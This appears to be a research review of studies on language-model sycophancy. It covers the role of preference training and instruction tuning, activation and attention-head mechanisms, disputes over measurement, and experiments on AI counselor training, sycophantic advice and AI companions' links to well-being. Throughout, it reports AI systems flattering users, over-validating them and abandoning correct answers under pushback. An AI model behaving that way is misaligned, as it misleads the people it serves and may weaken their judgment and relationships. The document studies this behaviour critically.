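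Most earlier work attributes sycophancy to preference training, the stage that uses raters' rankings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized version in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Sycophancy grows if answers that agree with a false belief have a higher average value of exp(β*r*) than answers that correct it.

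Suppose, hypothetically, that a model agrees with a false belief 50% of the time, that agreeing gets one more point of reward than correcting it, and that β is 1. Training then raises the rate of agreement to about 73%. If the model had started at 1%, the rate would rise to only about 2.7%. In this account, raters' bias enters the reward and training amplifies it, but only to the extent that the model already gives such answers. In the experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every setup tested.

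*Don't Blame The Preferences*, a November 2026 paper by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (the first author is Chao Péter Yang of Yale), disputes how much this matters in practice. They tested three small open models at each stage of training, measuring how often the models gave in to pushback on math and medical questions, agreed with users' opinions, and showed social sycophancy. Across the nine combinations of model and measure, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning, the earlier stage that uses sample answers. On the social measure, instruction tuning raised scores from 41–53% to 74–84%, and preference training then changed them by no more than about four points in either direction.

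The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chao Péter Yang and colleagues also found that, in the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers leaned further toward sycophancy than the rejected ones. Preference training can therefore push models toward sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues describe, without being the main source of it. It may also have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had already undergone preference training wrote part of the instruction data. The three models were also small, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

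These results also count against the expectation-gap explanation. Validation and indirectness rose sharply when the models learned from sample answers. If models had picked up validation from ordinary human conversation, it should already have been strong after the first stage of training, on web text. Framing was high from the start, so human writing is a more plausible source for it. The comparison is imperfect because models at the first stage often gave malformed answers, though the researchers also reported scores with the incoherent ones removed.

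When Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, instruction tuning had no clear effect on how well its checks for understanding matched people's, but preference training worsened the match. In their preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

### One behavior or several?

Sycophancy may have no single cause if the word covers several behaviors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and lavish praise. They found a separate direction for each in the models' activations. Steering along one direction changed the matching behavior and barely affected the others. The two forms of agreement looked nearly identical in the early layers and separated only in later ones.

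Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophantic agreement involve different attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. When a user stated a wrong answer, certain early heads carried that opinion forward. Disabling a few of them in a Llama model removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's correct answer.

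Neither study tested personal advice, but their results fit the effects of steering a model's assumptions, which changed validation a good deal, framing a little and factual agreement hardly at all. A model's mistaken assumption about what the user wants could explain why it comforts users too much, but may have little to do with why it abandons a correct answer.

The definition of sycophancy is also in doubt. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found five main ways of measuring it, including using invented user biographies and asking the model "Are you sure?" None of the studies measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias," when a study hasn't measured people's perceptions.

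Cheng and colleagues checked that their LLM judge broadly agreed with human labels. But those labels record only whether an answer is validating, and the definition of sycophancy also requires that the validation be unwarranted. Under the judge's instructions, "I am sorry that you have to go through this" counts as validation, whatever the user has been through. A lower score could therefore mean less flattery or just less sympathy, and distinguishing the two would require asking the people who receive the answers.

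## What conversations with AI do to people

Some of the group's projects use models to teach people social skills, while others examine whether using models for advice or company harms people. The studies range from a 75-minute training session to a follow-up after a year, and only the experiments can show cause and effect.

### An AI Partner and an AI Mentor

People learn skills such as resolving conflict mainly by practicing them, which takes a willing partner and an experienced coach, but coaches are scarce and expensive. *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Yang, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving both roles to AI. The AI Partner plays the other person in a difficult conversation, such as a patient, a student or a party to a dispute. The AI Mentor comments on how the learner handled it, using established theory from the field.

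"Social Skill Training with Large Language Models" argues that an AI Partner, which lets people practice conversations, can be useful long before it is perfect. Explaining a problem to a rubber duck helps people find their own mistakes, and role-playing with untrained classmates can also be useful. Therapy and other high-risk fields need a more consistent Partner, like the people trained to play patients in medical schools. An AI Mentor, which gives feedback, is harder to build because it has to follow a long conversation and because teaching a task can be harder than performing it. Yang and her coauthors think the effort is worthwhile because learners should keep the skill after they stop using the software.

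Yang's group already had some evidence for the Partner. In a controlled test, people who had used Rehearsal, the group's program for practicing conflicts, did better than the control groups when they later handled a conflict without help.

### The counselor trial

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested whether people learn more from the Partner and Mentor together than from the Partner alone. They recruited 94 people in the US and UK who were interested in counseling but had less than a year's experience. Each participant had a 10-minute text chat with one simulated patient, practiced for 20 minutes with a second, and had a final 10-minute chat with a third. The researchers randomly assigned participants to practice with or without feedback on each message they sent. GPT-4o played the patients, following instructions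 that experienced counselors helped write. A smaller model, trained on comments by therapy supervisors, wrote the feedback and suggested better replies.

Automatic classifiers then checked the messages in the first and last chats for strong uses of empathy, questions and reflections (restating what clients have said), and for poorly judged suggestions.

The trial's effect sizes are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.72 means a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random member of the other group about 69% of the time.

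| Share of messages with | Change, practice alone | Change, practice with feedback | Difference between groups (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points* | +5.4 points | 0.72* |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 points | +3.7 points* | 0.20 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points* | 0.22 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points* | −5.5 points | 0.02 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant results. People who received feedback improved significantly in reflections and questions from their first chat, while those who only practiced did not. But the two groups differed significantly from each other only in empathy. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of about 0.4, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit for the other skills.

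Practice alone may have reduced empathy, but the last patient may also have contributed to the drop. Louie and colleagues note that this patient was less forthcoming about emotions, which led learners to ask for more facts and show less empathy. Both groups met the same patient, so they can still be compared, but the drop within one group is harder to interpret. The researchers' other explanation is that the simulated patients resisted advice but did not respond differently to empathy, so learners had a reason to give less advice but not to show more empathy.

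The people who practiced alone also became more confident in their listening skills (*d* = 0.44) even though their measured empathy fell, so a survey of how much they felt they had learned would have been misleading.

The classifiers learned mostly from the same expert-annotated conversations as the feedback model, so the test may partly measure how well participants adopted the style that the feedback taught. Some participants disliked that style. One complained of being told to "regurgitate their feelings," and another, who had experience with substance-use cases, thought the feedback emphasized empathy when the counselor should have been worrying about a child's safety. The final chat was also with a simulated patient and took place soon after the practice, so it is unclear whether the gains last or help real clients. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it couldn't compare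 the system with ordinary teaching.

### From one conversation to three weeks

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually aren't trying to learn a skill, and the chatbot may simply agree with them. A Stanford team led by Myra Cheng, who also led the study of models' assumptions about users, published experiments on such agreement in *Science* in March 2026. Yang is not an author. Of just over 2,400 participants, 1,605 imagined themselves in a described conflict (Fortune, 2026). Others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. A single exchange with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They still preferred the agreeable AI (Stanford Report, 2026).

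Yang is the last author of *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a May 2026 working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues that follows people for longer. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterward.

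The researchers made three versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one to be sycophantic. The neutral version wrote an ordinary answer, and a second pass removed any validating language, since models tend toward sycophancy by default. The challenging version worked the same way but also received a hidden exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

The first three studies were short:

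- Study 1 (228 people) asked what support people want from someone close or from a chatbot, and linked emotional and esteem support with friends and family.
- Study 2 (391 people) found that one conversation with the sycophantic version provided more of both kinds of support than one with the neutral version.
- Study 3 (592 people) found that people who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

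Study 4 lasted three weeks and included 1,364 US adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns about a personal situation they chose from a list of 16 prompts. About 84% of them completed all 12.

Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic version became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (*d* = 0.20). The time they spent with other people did not change significantly, and their emotional well-being did not differ from that of users of the neutral or challenging version.

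### How firm is the three-week result?

A *d* of 0.20 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the neutral version would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, one of many that the researchers recorded alongside their main outcomes. The more outcomes a study tracks, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance, so this finding needs to be replicated with satisfaction as the main outcome.

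The comparison also can't show whether sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or neutral AI raised it. A group without AI could have helped to settle this, but its members took only the first and last surveys, and the study tracked social satisfaction in weekly ones. The surveys that everyone took covered three of the four main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) and self-enhancement (seeing oneself too favorably). In their discussion, Ibrahim and colleagues draw no conclusion about harm from any of these three. They base their claims about the long study on the fourth main outcome, the preference for AI over people as a source of advice, and on the exploratory satisfaction measure.

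The preference question was about "an AI chatbot" in general in the first survey, but about the particular chatbot each person was using in the weekly surveys. The researchers can compare groups and follow the weekly answers, but they cannot cleanly measure how preferences changed from before the study. They report that including the first answer in the analysis led to the same conclusion.

The study's design made an effect easier to find. The researchers wrote the prompts around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do harm there. Many requests for advice carry less risk. The researchers also compared a model instructed to flatter with one stripped of validation, and an ordinary chatbot probably falls somewhere between the two. All three versions used a release of GPT-4o from November 2024, more than a year before the experiments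 ran in early 2026. Newer models may flatter less, or in ways that are harder to notice.

Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. They also found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, which suggests a slight change in many users rather than a large one in a few. This is a good reason to take a small effect seriously if it is real and occurs in ordinary use, but it does not make either condition more certain. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effect grows, levels off or fades as the novelty passes.

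### Changing the model or letting users choose

One possible remedy is to let users pick a less flattering style. In Study 5, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions, labeled only Models A, B and C, and chose which they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say that their choice gave objective advice.

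Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that developers will mainly have to change the models. They also cite evidence that users sometimes push a model toward validation during a conversation. In their experiment, many people liked the sycophantic style even when they could choose alternatives. But participants chose after only three turns with each version, and nobody told them how the versions differed or what the longer study had found. The researchers say future work should test warnings and greater openness about a model's style. Nearly half of the participants chose something else, so any single default would displease many people.

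### Companions and well-being

Some people use chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock, Robert Kraut and Yang surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, totaling 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

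Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Well-being was the average of six survey items, including life satisfaction, belonging and loneliness. People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower on well-being, apparently in points on a seven-point scale, than others with similar intensity of use. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions or from their chats.

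Heavier use generally went with higher well-being in the survey measures, but not for people who mainly sought companionship. In Zhang and colleagues' regression, each standard deviation of extra intensity went with 0.30 more well-being for people with other main purposes, and with practically no change for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The link they report between companionship and low well-being was therefore stronger among heavy users, even though heavy companionship users felt about the same as light ones.

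The link to lower well-being is clearer for sharing personal matters. The corresponding sum is 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being. Both patterns were significant only when the researchers defined companionship by people's stated main purpose, a definition that roughly 130 participants met.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. This has led to claims that companions are worst for isolated people, as in the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Stanford Report (2026) likewise linked intense use by people with small social networks to poor well-being. The regression gives a different picture. With intensity *I* and network size *N* in standard deviations from the average, the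 relevant terms are:

well-being = 0.25*I* + 0.51*N* − 0.11*IN* + other terms

For someone with a small network (*N* = −1), an extra unit of intensity is associated with 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 more well-being, compared with 0.14 more for someone with a large network (*N* = 1). Isolated people reported lower well-being overall, but heavy users among them reported higher well-being than light users. Zhang and colleagues interpret the negative interaction term (−0.11) as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of human contact, which is also consistent with the equation. They found no meaningful evidence that the link between companionship and well-being depended on network size.

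### Why the correlation does not show that companions cause loneliness

Yang said in a statement quoted by PhillyVoice that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI." The survey cannot show that chatbots caused the loneliness, because it measured use and well-being at the same time. People who were already lonely may have turned to companions. A bereavement, an illness or a move to a new city could also lead to both loneliness and companion use, and statistical controls for age, gender and relationship status do not remove such causes. Using a companion could even comfort people somewhat and still be correlated with lower well-being, if the people who seek one start out much unhappier than everyone else. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot establish causality, and suggest randomly assigning people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else.

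Outside research also gives reason to avoid a single verdict. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used quasi-experiments, which imitate an experiment without random assignment, on social media data. Co-author Talayeh Aledavood stresses in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context.

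In September 2026, Yang's group released *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to confide in them more.

Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use. They found only indirect links, calculated by multiplying the associations along a path. For example, more intensive use at follow-up went with less time with people in person (−0.17), and more time in person went with higher well-being (about 0.14). The product is about −0.02, so by this route, chatbot use one standard deviation higher went with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The path from early use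 through continued use was about as weak, at −0.02 to −0.03.

Zhang and colleagues call this result consistent with chatbots displacing human contact. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they cannot show that anyone spent less time with other people after their chatbot use grew. The data would look much the same if someone became depressed during the year, withdrew from friends, and then turned to a chatbot.

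Dropout makes the estimates even less certain because 62.9% of the original participants did not return, many because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had initially reported lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured but acknowledge that others may remain.
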